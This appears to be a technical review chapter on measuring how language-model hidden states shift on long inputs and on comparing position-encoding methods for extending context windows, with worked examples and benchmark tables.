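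$$\text{MD}(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) .$$

The Mahalanobis distance, as used here, is the squared distance from the centre after rescaling the space so that reference states vary equally in every direction. Many texts use the name for its square root. A small step in a direction where the reference states hardly vary therefore counts as much as a large step in one where they vary a lot. This makes the measure sensitive to small shifts, but the model may not use the direction in which a state is unusual.

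Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, added a correction for variation that is common to all text. They fit a second, background Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to a broad collection of text and subtract the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = \text{MD}(x;\mu,\Sigma) - \text{MD}(x;\mu_0,\Sigma_0) .$$

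This *relative Mahalanobis distance* is negative for states that fit the reference set better than the background and positive for states that fit the background better.

They tested both measures on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. For each article they averaged the final-layer states of the model's encoder, the part that reads the input, and fitted the reference Gaussian to 10,000 such averages. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar article lies further out than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the plain distance scored 0.651, the relative distance 0.828, and a linear classifier trained to separate BBC articles from general web text 0.997. All three scored at least 0.974 on Reddit posts. The perplexity of the model's own summaries scored 0.424 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is below chance,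 so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its input is familiar.

These tests varied the source of the text, not its length, but the method applies to length too. The reference Gaussian would be fitted to activations from short texts, and the background Gaussian to activations from texts of all lengths.

### A small shift in 4,096 dimensions

An invented example shows why the plain distance did poorly on similar articles. Suppose that the reference states follow a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the number of channels in Llama 3 8B, and that the mean and covariance are known exactly. The distance of a reference state is then 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 91$. Now suppose that long inputs shift every dimension by 0.1 standard deviations. The average distance rises by

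$$4096 \times 0.1^2 \approx 41 ,$$

which is less than half a standard deviation. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary tokens would catch only about 12% of the shifted ones.

Averaging the distances of 100 independent tokens reduces the standard deviation to 9, so the same 41 becomes easy to see. The table shows better ways to use the same data. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation.

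| Quantity | No shift | Shift of 0.1 per dimension | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD of one token | 4,096 ± 91 | 4,137 ± 91 | 0.45 |
| Average MD of 100 tokens | 4,096 ± 9 | 4,137 ± 9 | 4.5 |
| MD of the average state of 100 tokens, times 100 | 4,096 ± 91 | 8,192 ± 157 | 45 |
| RMD of one token, background centred on the shifted states | −41 ± 13 | +41 ± 13 | 6.4 |

Averaging the states before computing the distance works ten times better than averaging the distances, because averaging the states cancels the random differences between tokens and keeps the shift.

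The last row shows that a single token is enough to detect the shift when its direction is known. Plain Mahalanobis distance adds up random variation over all 4,096 dimensions, whereas relative distance, when both Gaussians have the same covariance, depends only on the state's position along the line between the two centres. A shift that can't be detected from one token's plain Mahalanobis distance can therefore move a linear probe by as much as 6.4 standard deviations if the probe is aligned with the shift.

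Errors in the estimated mean and covariance can be larger than the shift. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million separate entries. When the fit uses 10,000 independent tokens, those tokens have an average distance of about 4,096, but new tokens from the same distribution average about 6,900. With a million tokens, the excess falls to 17, which is still nearly half of the 41 in the example. Long inputs must therefore be compared with reference states that were not used in the fit.

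### When one Gaussian does not fit

Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the reference states form a single cluster around their mean. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested this assumption for text generators in *RAINPROOF* and found that it fails. Classification methods usually handle this by fitting one Gaussian to each class, but text generation has no obvious classes.

For example, suppose one channel has values near $-5$ in half of the reference states and near $+5$ in the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 26. A state with the value 0, which almost never occurs, gets the lowest possible distance, while a typical state with the value 5 gets 0.96.

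Massive activations are an extreme case of separate groups. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some channel and the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted standard deviation is about 100. Shifting the ordinary tokens by 10, ten times their own standard deviation, then changes their distance by only 0.01. Fitting the Gaussian without the tokens that have massive activations solves this problem.

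### Nearest-neighbour distance

The distance from a new state to the closest state in the reference set does not depend on any assumption about the shape of the reference distribution. In the example with two groups, a state at 0 would correctly appear far from both.

However, the result depends on the number of reference states, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the squared distance to the nearest reference state is about 7,700 with 1,000 reference states and about 7,450 with a million. That difference of about 250 is roughly six times the 41 that the shift adds, so comparisons are valid only between reference sets of equal size. Real states vary mostly in far fewer directions, which makes close neighbours easier to find, but the distance still depends on set size.

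Nearest-neighbour distance can also grow when nothing is wrong. Lubana and colleagues found that states become more varied with position well within the trained length, and more varied states are further from their neighbours, including each other. A fairer test compares the distance from late states to early ones with the distance between late states from different texts.

### Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder

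A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the shape of the reference set from examples. It turns a state $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state from the rest:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) should have more trouble rebuilding a state $x$ that is unlike its training examples, so the error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ between the state and its reconstruction $\hat x$ should rise. Researchers often divide the average error by the variance of the states, which gives 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average state. A second measure is the number of active features, meaning those left after the function $\sigma$ sets weak ones to zero. Neither measure detects every shift, since an SAE can rebuild an unusual combination of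 familiar features quite accurately.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on texts longer than those used to train them. The 256 SAEs covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and were trained on documents cut to 1,024 tokens. The test used 166 long documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The number of active features could rise only because the test used a threshold that keeps 50 features on average, instead of the training rule, which keeps exactly 50.

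The 12% probably overstates the effect of length. The long documents came from a different collection than the training text, so the type of text changed along with the length. The baseline also includes the start of each document, where states are easier to rebuild. He et al. describe the degradation as converging at around 8,192 tokens, but their documents end there, so the test does not cover longer contexts.

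Two other groups measured how SAE error depends on position, but only within the lengths their SAEs were trained for. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used 1,024-token sequences and a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Error in the residual stream rose quickly over the first few tokens and then more and more slowly. Error in the attention layer's output was almost flat after 100 tokens, and error in the MLP's output peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

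Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained the SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* on sequences of only 64 tokens and also found later tokens harder to reconstruct. They suggest that later states contain more features, which fits the growing variety of states that Lubana and colleagues measured. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the two most frequently active features tracked position, with one more active later in the text and the other more active earlier. Training on 64 positions provides no examples of how such features should behave at position 10,000.

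None of these tests exceeded the language model's trained context length. Meta trained Llama 3.1 for inputs of about 128,000 tokens, so inputs of 8,192 tokens were longer than the SAEs' training texts but within the model's trained range. The 12% is therefore evidence of how well SAEs trained on short texts transfer to longer ones, not of how hidden states shift beyond the trained context length.

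### How a few huge tokens hide the error

Dividing an SAE's reconstruction error by the variance of the states makes the result sensitive to massive activations. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each lie at a squared distance of 100 from the average state, and one token with a massive activation lies at a squared distance of 1,000,000. If the SAE reconstructs the massive token perfectly but leaves 30% of the variance of the ordinary tokens unexplained, its overall error is about 0.3%.

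Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this happens in most of the ten language models they studied. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the *first principal component*. If $w_1$ is the share of the variance in that direction, the overall error splits exactly into two parts:

$$E_{\text{total}} = w_1 E_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\, E_{\text{rest}} .$$

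SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the total error is close to $(1-w_1)E_{\text{rest}}$. The table shows the errors of SAEs with 64 active features. Delisle and Tan defined the largest tokens as those whose states are more than ten times as far from the average state as the median token's.

| Model | Total error, all tokens | Total error without the largest tokens | Error outside the first component, all tokens |
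|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43% | 9.4% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% | 12.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 17.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 1.4% | 32.3% |

In GPT-2, removing a small group of tokens raises the measured error more than twentyfold, although the SAE and the remaining tokens are the same.

The effect varies with input length, which makes it especially relevant to long inputs. Delisle and Tan ran a published SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, on text cut into contexts of three lengths:

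| Context length (tokens) | Share of variance in the first component | Total error | Error outside the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

As the context grows, the SAE's error relative to total variance increases fivefold, while its error outside the first component falls slightly. The likely explanation is that first tokens have huge activations and each context has only one, so 100,000 tokens contain about 780 first tokens at the shortest length and 49 at the longest. Having fewer of them reduces the total variance by which the error is divided. Other tokens also contribute to this variance, since one direction still holds 80% of it in 128-token contexts after the first token is dropped. The longest contexts also differ in that they consist of several texts joined together.

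This problem probably does not explain the Llama Scope result. He et al. scaled the error by a fixed constant and left the opening marker out of training. Delisle and Tan examined these SAEs and found that the error outside the first component was only 2% to 6% higher than the total.

With some SAEs, the distortion can also go the other way, and error could appear to fall as inputs get longer simply because tokens with extremely large states become rarer. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, was trained on data with these states removed. On all tokens, one of its SAEs had an error of 102% at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, worse than always guessing the average. Removing 0.8% of the tokens lowered this to 24%.

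Dropping the first token is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Filtering tokens by activation size or measuring error outside the first component is safer. Past the trained length, the tokens with huge activations are also worth measuring separately, because they support the attention sinks that fail there.

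### Separating position from content

All of these measures depend on a text's content as well as its length. Long documents tend to be books, code or legal papers, while short ones are more often web pages. Kramár and colleagues lengthened their prompts by padding them with code, so length and type of text changed together. A better design places the same passage after unrelated texts of different lengths.

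Take a passage of 200 tokens and a set of prefixes, all of one document type. Cut the prefixes to several lengths $L$, for example 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, with some lengths on each side of the trained context length. Run the model on each prefix followed by the passage, and keep only the states of the passage. The tokens are then identical in every run. For passage token $t$, the shift caused by length is

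$$\Delta_t(L) = \bar h_t(L) - \bar h_t(L_0) ,$$

where $\bar h_t(L)$ is the average state over many different prefixes of length $L$, and $L_0$ is the shortest length.

The average removes most of the effect of each prefix's content, but some noise remains. With 50 prefixes per length and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations per dimension, the squared length of $\Delta_t$ would come out at about 205 instead of 41. Splitting the prefixes into two halves, $A$ and $B$, fixes this. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product

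$$\Delta_t^{A}(L)^\top \Delta_t^{B}(L)$$

has the right average. With 50 prefixes in each half, it would be about 41 with a standard deviation of 3.

The difference in hidden states between two prefixes of the same length gives a baseline for judging shifts caused by length. If changing the length moves the states less than changing the prefix does, the model probably handles the change, unless the shift is in an unusual direction. Huber and colleagues' repeated-block experiment also held the tokens fixed, but the model could copy from earlier repetitions, which unrelated prefixes prevent.

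The design introduces an abrupt change of subject, which is unusual in natural documents, so the first few tokens of the passage are best left out. It also removes the legitimate effects of a long, relevant context, which may change the states more than length alone does.

Placing the same passage after unrelated prefixes of different lengths makes it easy to check whether a shift matters. An unrelated prefix contains almost nothing that helps to predict the passage, so the prediction loss on the passage should be about the same at every length, and any rise is a sign of damage. The check is needed because unfamiliar states and bad outputs do not always occur together. Darrin and colleagues found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs can reject texts that a model translates well and accept texts that it translates badly.

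## Position interpolation and other methods of context extension

Slow rotary pairs that turn further than they did in training cause most of the sudden failure past the trained length, so most methods of context extension change how these pairs turn. Nearly all of them fit one formula. Let $L$ be the trained length, $L'$ the new length and $s = L'/L$ the *extension factor*. The method replaces the speed of pair $i$ by

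$$\theta'_i = \frac{\theta_i}{s_i},$$

and methods differ mainly in how they choose the slowing factors $s_i$.

For example, suppose Llama 3 8B's context is extended fourfold, from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. Pair 42 needs about 34,500 tokens for a full turn, so it covers 85 degrees of the circle in training and would reach 342 degrees at the new length if its rotation were left unchanged. Pair 24 needs only about 860 tokens and completes 9.5 turns in training, so the longer context would not take it into any new part of the circle.

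### One factor for every pair

Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed the simplest choice, $s_i = s$ for every pair, in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023). Turning every pair $s$ times more slowly is the same as dividing every position by $s$. With $s = 4$, token 10,000 gets position 2,500 and token 10,001 gets position 2,500.25, which lies between two trained positions. Pair 42 reaches 85 degrees at the longest offset, as in training.

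Interpolation also changes the rotation for every distance seen in training. A head may attend to the previous token because its scores peak at the rotation for an offset of 1. After fourfold interpolation, that rotation belongs to the token four places back, so the head copies the wrong token's value into the residual stream. This happens at every position, even in a text of 50 tokens. Slowly rotating pairs are affected too. At an offset of 6,000, which is within the trained range, pair 42 turns 16 degrees instead of 63.

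Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their interpolated LLaMA models. *YaRN* (2023), by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, puts the amount of fine-tuning data at a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude less than pre-training uses. The fine-tuned models retained their ability on short-context tasks relatively well.

### Sparing the fast pairs

A Reddit user called bloc97 posted a gentler schedule in June 2023. *NTK-aware scaling* leaves the fastest pair alone, slows the slowest by the full factor, and spreads the pairs between them evenly on a logarithmic scale:

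$$s_i = s^{\,2i/(d_k-2)} .$$

This amounts to raising the base of the rotary encoding, in the example from 500,000 to about 2.04 million. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The theory suggests that networks have difficulty learning rapidly varying functions, which is a reason to leave the fast pairs unchanged.

For pair 42 the exponent is two thirds, so NTK-aware scaling slows the pair by a factor of 2.5. The pair still reaches 136 degrees at 32,768 tokens, 50 degrees beyond anything in training. Of the 29 pairs that don't complete a full turn in training, only the slowest stays within its trained range. NTK-aware scaling distorts short distances less than position interpolation does, but it only partly fixes the problem of pairs rotating past their trained range.

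*Dynamic NTK*, which another Reddit user, emozilla, posted the same year, computes $s$ from the current length instead of fixing it in advance. A text of 8,192 tokens or fewer gets the original rotations. At 16,384 tokens, $s$ is 2 and pair 42 reaches 108 degrees. Dong and colleagues used this method when they found that the average hidden states stretch with the text, by a ratio of 3.75 for a fourfold extension. Slower rotation in the attention scores therefore also changes the residual stream, bringing the average state at each late position close to an average state from training.

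YaRN sorts the pairs by the number of turns $r_i = L/T_i$ they complete in training:

$$\theta'_i = \theta_i\left[\frac{1-\gamma_i}{s} + \gamma_i\right], \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} 0 & r_i < 1 \\ \dfrac{r_i - 1}{31} & 1 \le r_i \le 32 \\ 1 & r_i > 32 \end{cases}$$

When YaRN extends the context of Llama 3 8B by a factor of 4, it leaves the rotation speed of rotary pairs 0 to 18 unchanged, slows pairs 35 to 63 by the full factor of 4, and slows the 16 pairs between them by intermediate amounts. Pair 42 therefore rotates by at most 85 degrees, as it did in training. Pair 24 slows by a factor of 2.2, although it already covered the full circle in training. YaRN also sharpens the attention scores to counter the dilution of attention over more tokens.

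Gelberg and colleagues examined the effect of rescaling in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a twofold context extension. A head that uses fast pairs to attend by relative position kept nearly the same average attention pattern. Another head, which uses slow pairs to attend by content, moved much of its weight to different tokens around the fact it was supposed to retrieve. They argue that no rescaling can avoid this shift, because a pair that turns less than once in training must be slowed by at least $s$ to keep its angles in range, which changes the angles a lot at long distances.

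When each pair can have its own factor, LongRoPE (Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary search on validation tasks to look for the best set. In *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that this gives very long windows with little harm at short range, but requires one search per model. The formula doesn't fix the factor for pair 42 in advance, but keeping its angle inside the trained arc requires a factor of at least 4.

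Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MrRoPE*, keep YaRN's three groups and change only the schedule in the middle. They treat RoPE as a number system in which each pair is a digit and the slow pairs are the high digits. Extending the context then means enlarging the base of some digits, and the question is which ones. If the middle group takes $n$ steps from no slowing to full slowing, a pair $k$ steps in gets

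$$s_i = s^{\,k/n} \ \text{(MrRoPE-Uni)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_i = s^{\,\frac{k(k+1)}{n(n+1)}} \ \text{(MrRoPE-Pro)} .$$

MrRoPE-Pro slows the faster middle pairs very little and does most of its slowing in the last few, while YaRN does the reverse. The table applies each schedule to the example, where $n = 17$ and pair 24 is six steps in.

| Method | Slowing factor of pair 42 | Largest angle of pair 42 at 32,768 tokens | Slowing factor of pair 24 |
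|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 342° | 1 |
| Position interpolation | 4 | 85° | 4 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 2.5 | 136° | 1.7 |
| YaRN | 4 | 85° | 2.2 |
| MrRoPE-Uni | 4 | 85° | 1.6 |
| MrRoPE-Pro | 4 | 85° | 1.2 |

Tian and colleagues tested these schedules on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-3B without further training. On RULER, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 86.6 with MrRoPE-Pro and 79.9 with YaRN at 128,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens the scores were 96.2 and 95.5. Qwen2.5-3B, extended from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, gained 7 points at 64,000 tokens but only 3 at 128,000. On InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs over 100,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B retrieved the right value for a key 27% of the time with MrRoPE-Pro and 9% with YaRN. The average over six tasks rose only from 44% to 49.8%.

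The improvements are consistent and support the idea of disturbing well-trained pairs as little as possible. The theoretical argument is weaker. It is based on the sum of $\cos(m\theta_i)$ over all pairs, which is the score of a token identical to the query at distance $m$ if every pair matters equally. The supposed limit of the window is the distance at which this sum first reaches zero. With Llama 2's settings, that is about 1,000 tokens for plain RoPE, 6,000 for YaRN and 28,000 for MrRoPE-Pro. But Llama 2 works well up to 4,096 tokens without any extension, so the limit is not a real one, and trained models do not use their pairs equally.

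### Wider reach at coarser resolution

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie explain what slowing a pair gains and loses in terms of its contrast $1 - \cos(\theta r)$ between distances $r$ and 0. The pair's *field* is the range over which this contrast keeps growing with distance. Its *resolution length* is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches some threshold $\tau$:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{\pi}{\theta}, \qquad \Delta_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\arccos(1-\tau)}{\theta} .$$

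Dividing $\theta$ by $s$ multiplies each pair's field by $s$. With fourfold interpolation, the field of pair 42 grows from about 17,000 tokens to 69,000. The fastest pair's contrast between neighbouring tokens falls from 0.46 to 0.03, and every other pair separates neighbours even less.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how the relevant distances change with the length of the text. If every relevant distance $r$ becomes $sr$ in a text $s$ times as long, the slowed pair gives exactly the same contrast as before, because $\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\theta}{s}\, s r\big) = \cos(\theta r)$. If the distances stay the same, the slowed pair distinguishes them less sharply.

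Wu and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of eight item–label pairs followed by a query, where the answer was always the label of the fifth pair. At that length, the network could find the answer by attending either to the middle of the sequence or a fixed distance back from the query. With sixteen pairs and no change to the rotation, it attended the same fixed distance back. With twofold position interpolation, its attention moved to the middle. Interpolation therefore helps if the task is to find the middle pair and hurts if the task is to find the pair a fixed distance back.

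A longer text of short sums contains more sums, but the digits within each sum stay the same distance apart. On such texts, Llama 2 7B did well up to its trained context length and failed beyond it. Position interpolation gave it some accuracy at longer lengths but lowered its accuracy within the trained length, even on short texts.

Ordinary language should fall somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues argue that its dependencies stretch, at least roughly. They tokenised the same pretraining text with vocabularies of different sizes, which changes how many tokens a passage takes up, and found similar profiles of mutual information between tokens at each distance. This support is only indirect, because a different tokeniser rescales the same text evenly, whereas a longer document adds new material. A word in a 100,000-token novel still depends mainly on the sentence around it, so a method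 that keeps exact rotations for nearby tokens and compresses only those for distant tokens would suit such text better.

### Reusing trained offsets

Self-Extend, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. It leaves the speeds alone and changes the position numbers instead. Nearby tokens keep their exact positions, while distant tokens share positions in groups. Jet-Long, which Tang, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2026, adds a group size that depends on the current length $n$:

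$$G = \max\!\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{n}{L} \right\rceil\right), \qquad f(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{G} \right\rfloor .$$

A key within 2,048 tokens of the query keeps its ordinary rotation. For more distant keys, the model rotates both query and key according to the positions $f(x)$. In the Llama 3 example, where $G$ is 4, a token 20,000 places back gets the rotation for an offset of about 5,000, which again keeps pair 42 within 85 degrees. Each distant offset becomes a whole number that occurred in training. Tokens within a group keep their own keys and values, but their rotations no longer distinguish their order.

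The mapping has a jump. A key 2,048 places back has its true rotation, but the next key back has the rotation for an offset of about 512, which another key nearer the query already uses. The group size also jumps from 1 to 2 at 8,193 tokens, although the text is only one token too long. Neither jump seems to do much harm. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B and 8B was almost the same with any local window from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With no local window, RULER accuracy fell to between 1% and 5%, which shows how much a model depends on the exact order of nearby tokens.

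Jet-Long changes the group size $G$ during generation. When $G$ changes, it corrects the rotation of the stored keys but does not recompute the hidden states that produced the stored keys and values. A token processed when $G$ was 1 keeps its old state while later tokens attend to it under $G = 2$. The same text can therefore produce different activations depending on whether the model reads all of it at once or generates part of it. Comparisons of activations across lengths should keep the division between read and generated text fixed.

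*Jet-Long* reports the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an Alibaba model with a native window of 256K, on RULER at up to four times that length:

| Method | 256K (native) | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

At 512K the unmodified model beats YaRN by 7 points. YaRN does better only at 1M, where the unmodified model breaks down. YaRN is weak here because its scaling factor is fixed, so it slows the rotations by a factor of up to four even for texts that need no extension. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, this lowered scores so much at short lengths that YaRN averaged 53.0 over lengths from 4K to 128K, compared with 60.9 for the unmodified model and 73.9 for Jet-Long.

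Jet-Long's advantage over other methods is less consistent. On a post-trained Qwen3-8B at 64K, Dynamic NTK scored 77.6 and Jet-Long 74.9. At 128K, Jet-Long and Self-Extend scored about the same, at 68.9 and 68.5. Jet-Long led most clearly on the Llama 3 8B base model at 128K, sixteen times its trained length, where it scored 43.9 against 31.9 for Self-Extend and 12.2 for YaRN.

That last figure differs by 68 points from the 79.9 that Tian and colleagues report for YaRN on Llama 3 8B at the same length on the same benchmark. They used the instruction-tuned version and *Jet-Long* used the base model, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in prompts, scoring or settings probably contribute. Scores for the same method in different papers are therefore not comparable, and only the rankings within each paper are very informative.

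Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPE*, question whether a method should use the whole trained window, since long offsets are rare in training. They compressed the positions of book texts by different amounts and measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. For short inputs, perplexity was lowest when the positions spanned only part of the trained window. For long inputs, it was lowest when they spanned the full window, as they do in Jet-Long. LaMPE fits an S-shaped curve to these best spans for each model and keeps exact spacing for the nearest and the farthest tokens.

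Compressing a text's positions into a shorter range can help even within a model's trained window. Llama 3.1 8B's trained window already covers 128K tokens, but on InfiniteBench at up to 128K, LaMPE, which compresses positions this way, raised the model's average score from 54.8 to 62.9, while YaRN lowered it to 47.0. LaMPE also raised the model's success at retrieving a value by key from 54.8% to 92.6%. None of the offsets were new to the model, so long positions inside a trained window can still be weakly trained.

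### Removing position encoding after pretraining

If slowing the slow pairs always disturbs the heads that match content, one alternative is DroPE, a method by Gelberg and colleagues that removes RoPE from every layer of a pretrained model. They then resume training for a while, only at the original context length, and call this step recalibration. Pair 42 then has no angle at any distance, so longer inputs can't produce angles the model hasn't seen in training.

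Gelberg and colleagues begin training with RoPE because models without it learn more slowly. At the start of training, all token vectors are close to one another, so attention without rotation is nearly uniform. They prove that the gradients that would create patterns such as "attend to the previous token" then stay small. In their measurements, these gradients were far smaller without RoPE than with it, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

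They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and a further 2 billion without. It matched the perplexity of a model trained on all 16 billion tokens with RoPE. At twice the trained length, they tested how often each model retrieved planted facts:

| Model | One key among many | Several keys at once |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unmodified | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 0.5% | 17.8% |
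| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| No position encoding from the start | 36.2% | 9.2% |
| DroPE | 41.6% | 28.0% |

With one key, the model that never had RoPE shows most of DroPE's gain over the rescaled models, so most of the gain comes from the absence of rotation. With several keys, that model does badly and DroPE's advantage comes from its RoPE training phase, though even DroPE fails more often than it succeeds.

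The method also works on existing models. SmolLM-360M, a small open model pre-trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its scores on short benchmarks after less than 5 billion tokens of recalibration. Gelberg and colleagues continued for 30 to 120 billion tokens and normalised queries and keys to keep training stable. The resulting model scored 74.9 on a needle test, against 48.3 for YaRN. They recalibrated Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens, and its average on three long-document tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 for YaRN.

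These results are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Dong and colleagues and the study of causal transformers without position encoding both found that such models collapse soon after the trained length and that sharper attention repairs much of the damage. Deleting the rotations does not address the dilution of attention. Part of the difference may come from the normalised queries and keys in the SmolLM runs, but the half-billion-parameter model did not have them. Perplexity and retrieval also measure different things. Reporting both for a DroPE model at several multiples of its trained length would resolve the discrepancy.

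### The controlled comparison of 2024

Researchers who propose a context extension method usually choose the models and data on which they compare it with baselines. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied every method to the same Llama 2 7B model, extended the window from 4K to 32K tokens, and used the same billion tokens of long text to fine-tune the methods that need it. The table gives perplexity on books at 32K, the score for finding a planted fact, and RULER accuracy at 32K and at 64K, which is outside the fine-tuned range.

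| Method | Weights | Perplexity, 32K | Planted fact | RULER, 32K | RULER, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic NTK | unchanged | 14.52 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Self-Extend | unchanged | 6.11 | 25.8 | 29.5 | 9.3 |
| Position interpolation | fine-tuned | 5.95 | 42.1 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | fine-tuned | 5.93 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| CLEX (learned scaling) | fine-tuned | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
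| Dynamic NTK | fine-tuned | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 | 46.3 |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference. Fine-tuned position interpolation and YaRN broke down completely at 64K, where they were again extrapolating directly, but from a longer context length. Methods that adjust their scaling factor to the input length kept part of their accuracy.

Lu and colleagues conclude that Dynamic NTK works best, but they searched for better scaling factors only for that method, because the default hurt it on short inputs. They kept the original factors for position interpolation and YaRN. They also conclude that perplexity tracks performance on real tasks. This correlation holds across methods of very different quality but is too loose to rank similar ones. Position interpolation and YaRN, for example, have almost the same perplexity at 32K, but their RULER scores differ by 21 points.

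Context extension brought a small gain on ordinary long documents. On LongBench, where inputs average about 7,500 tokens, the original model scored 32.9 on inputs cut to 4K tokens, and the best extended model scored 35.3. Extension raised the loss on tokens early in a text and lowered it on later ones.

Training-free methods have improved a lot since then, partly because the underlying models are better. Self-Extend scored 29.5 on RULER with Llama 2 at eight times its trained length. In the *Jet-Long* experiments, it scored 58.3 with the base version of Llama 3 8B at the same multiple. Dynamic NTK, which scored almost nothing with unchanged weights in 2024, reached 28.9 in the same Llama 3 test and 63.6 with the post-trained Qwen3-8B at four times its trained length. Better schedules explain some of the remaining improvement. But *Jet-Long* includes no fine-tuned models, so the 2024 finding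 that fine-tuning beats every training-free method has yet to be tested on current models.

### How open models reach long windows

A model's developers, unlike outsiders, can train it on long texts from some stage onwards, but this takes a lot of compute. Tian and colleagues cite 57,740 GPU hours for extending Llama 2 70B to 32K by continued training. Early extended models therefore used rescaling followed by light fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Lu and colleagues list Vicuna and Together's 32K version of Llama 2 among those built on position interpolation.

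Later open models mostly train on long sequences for the final part of training and rescale position encodings only to go beyond that length. Meta trained Llama 3.1 for contexts of about 128K tokens. Qwen3's original release needs YaRN beyond 32K, while the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B handles 256K without it. Olmo 3 combines the two approaches by using YaRN already in pre-training.

Other models mix layers with and without position encoding. Llama 4 Scout does this, and *Jet-Long* lists another example, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, which combines attention with recurrent layers. The layers without encoding have no angles that could leave the trained range. The layers with RoPE supply the order of nearby tokens, and if their attention is limited to a short distance, their offsets also stay within the trained range.

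Small experiments show that combining RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding does not by itself guarantee stability. In Huo and Li's small model, six of the eight layers use RoPE over a short window, and the other two attend to everything without position encoding. On 16,000-token inputs from a novel, its perplexity reached 390. YaRN raised this slightly to 421, although it had lowered perplexity from 62.9 to 20.7 on text like the training data. Replacing the ordinary RoPE angles in the windowed layers with a repeating cycle lowered perplexity on the novel to 113. Further training at 1,536 tokens lowered the three figures to 204 with ordinary RoPE, 158 with YaRN and 98 with the repeating cycle. These models are tiny, so the ranking may not hold at scale, but interpolation that works on text like the training data can evidently fail on a book.

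### What extension leaves unrepaired

Every method that slows well-trained pairs loses some precision at short range. Qiao and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, with YaRN set for an eightfold extension, on five benchmarks of short questions that don't need a long window. Accuracy fell on all five, by 3.6 to 9.1 points. Methods that switch off for short inputs avoid this loss until the input passes the trained length. Past that length, Jet-Long still blurs the order of distant tokens. It did worse than a smooth rescaling of the same distant positions on several RULER tasks at 128K, including counting common words, although it did better on average.

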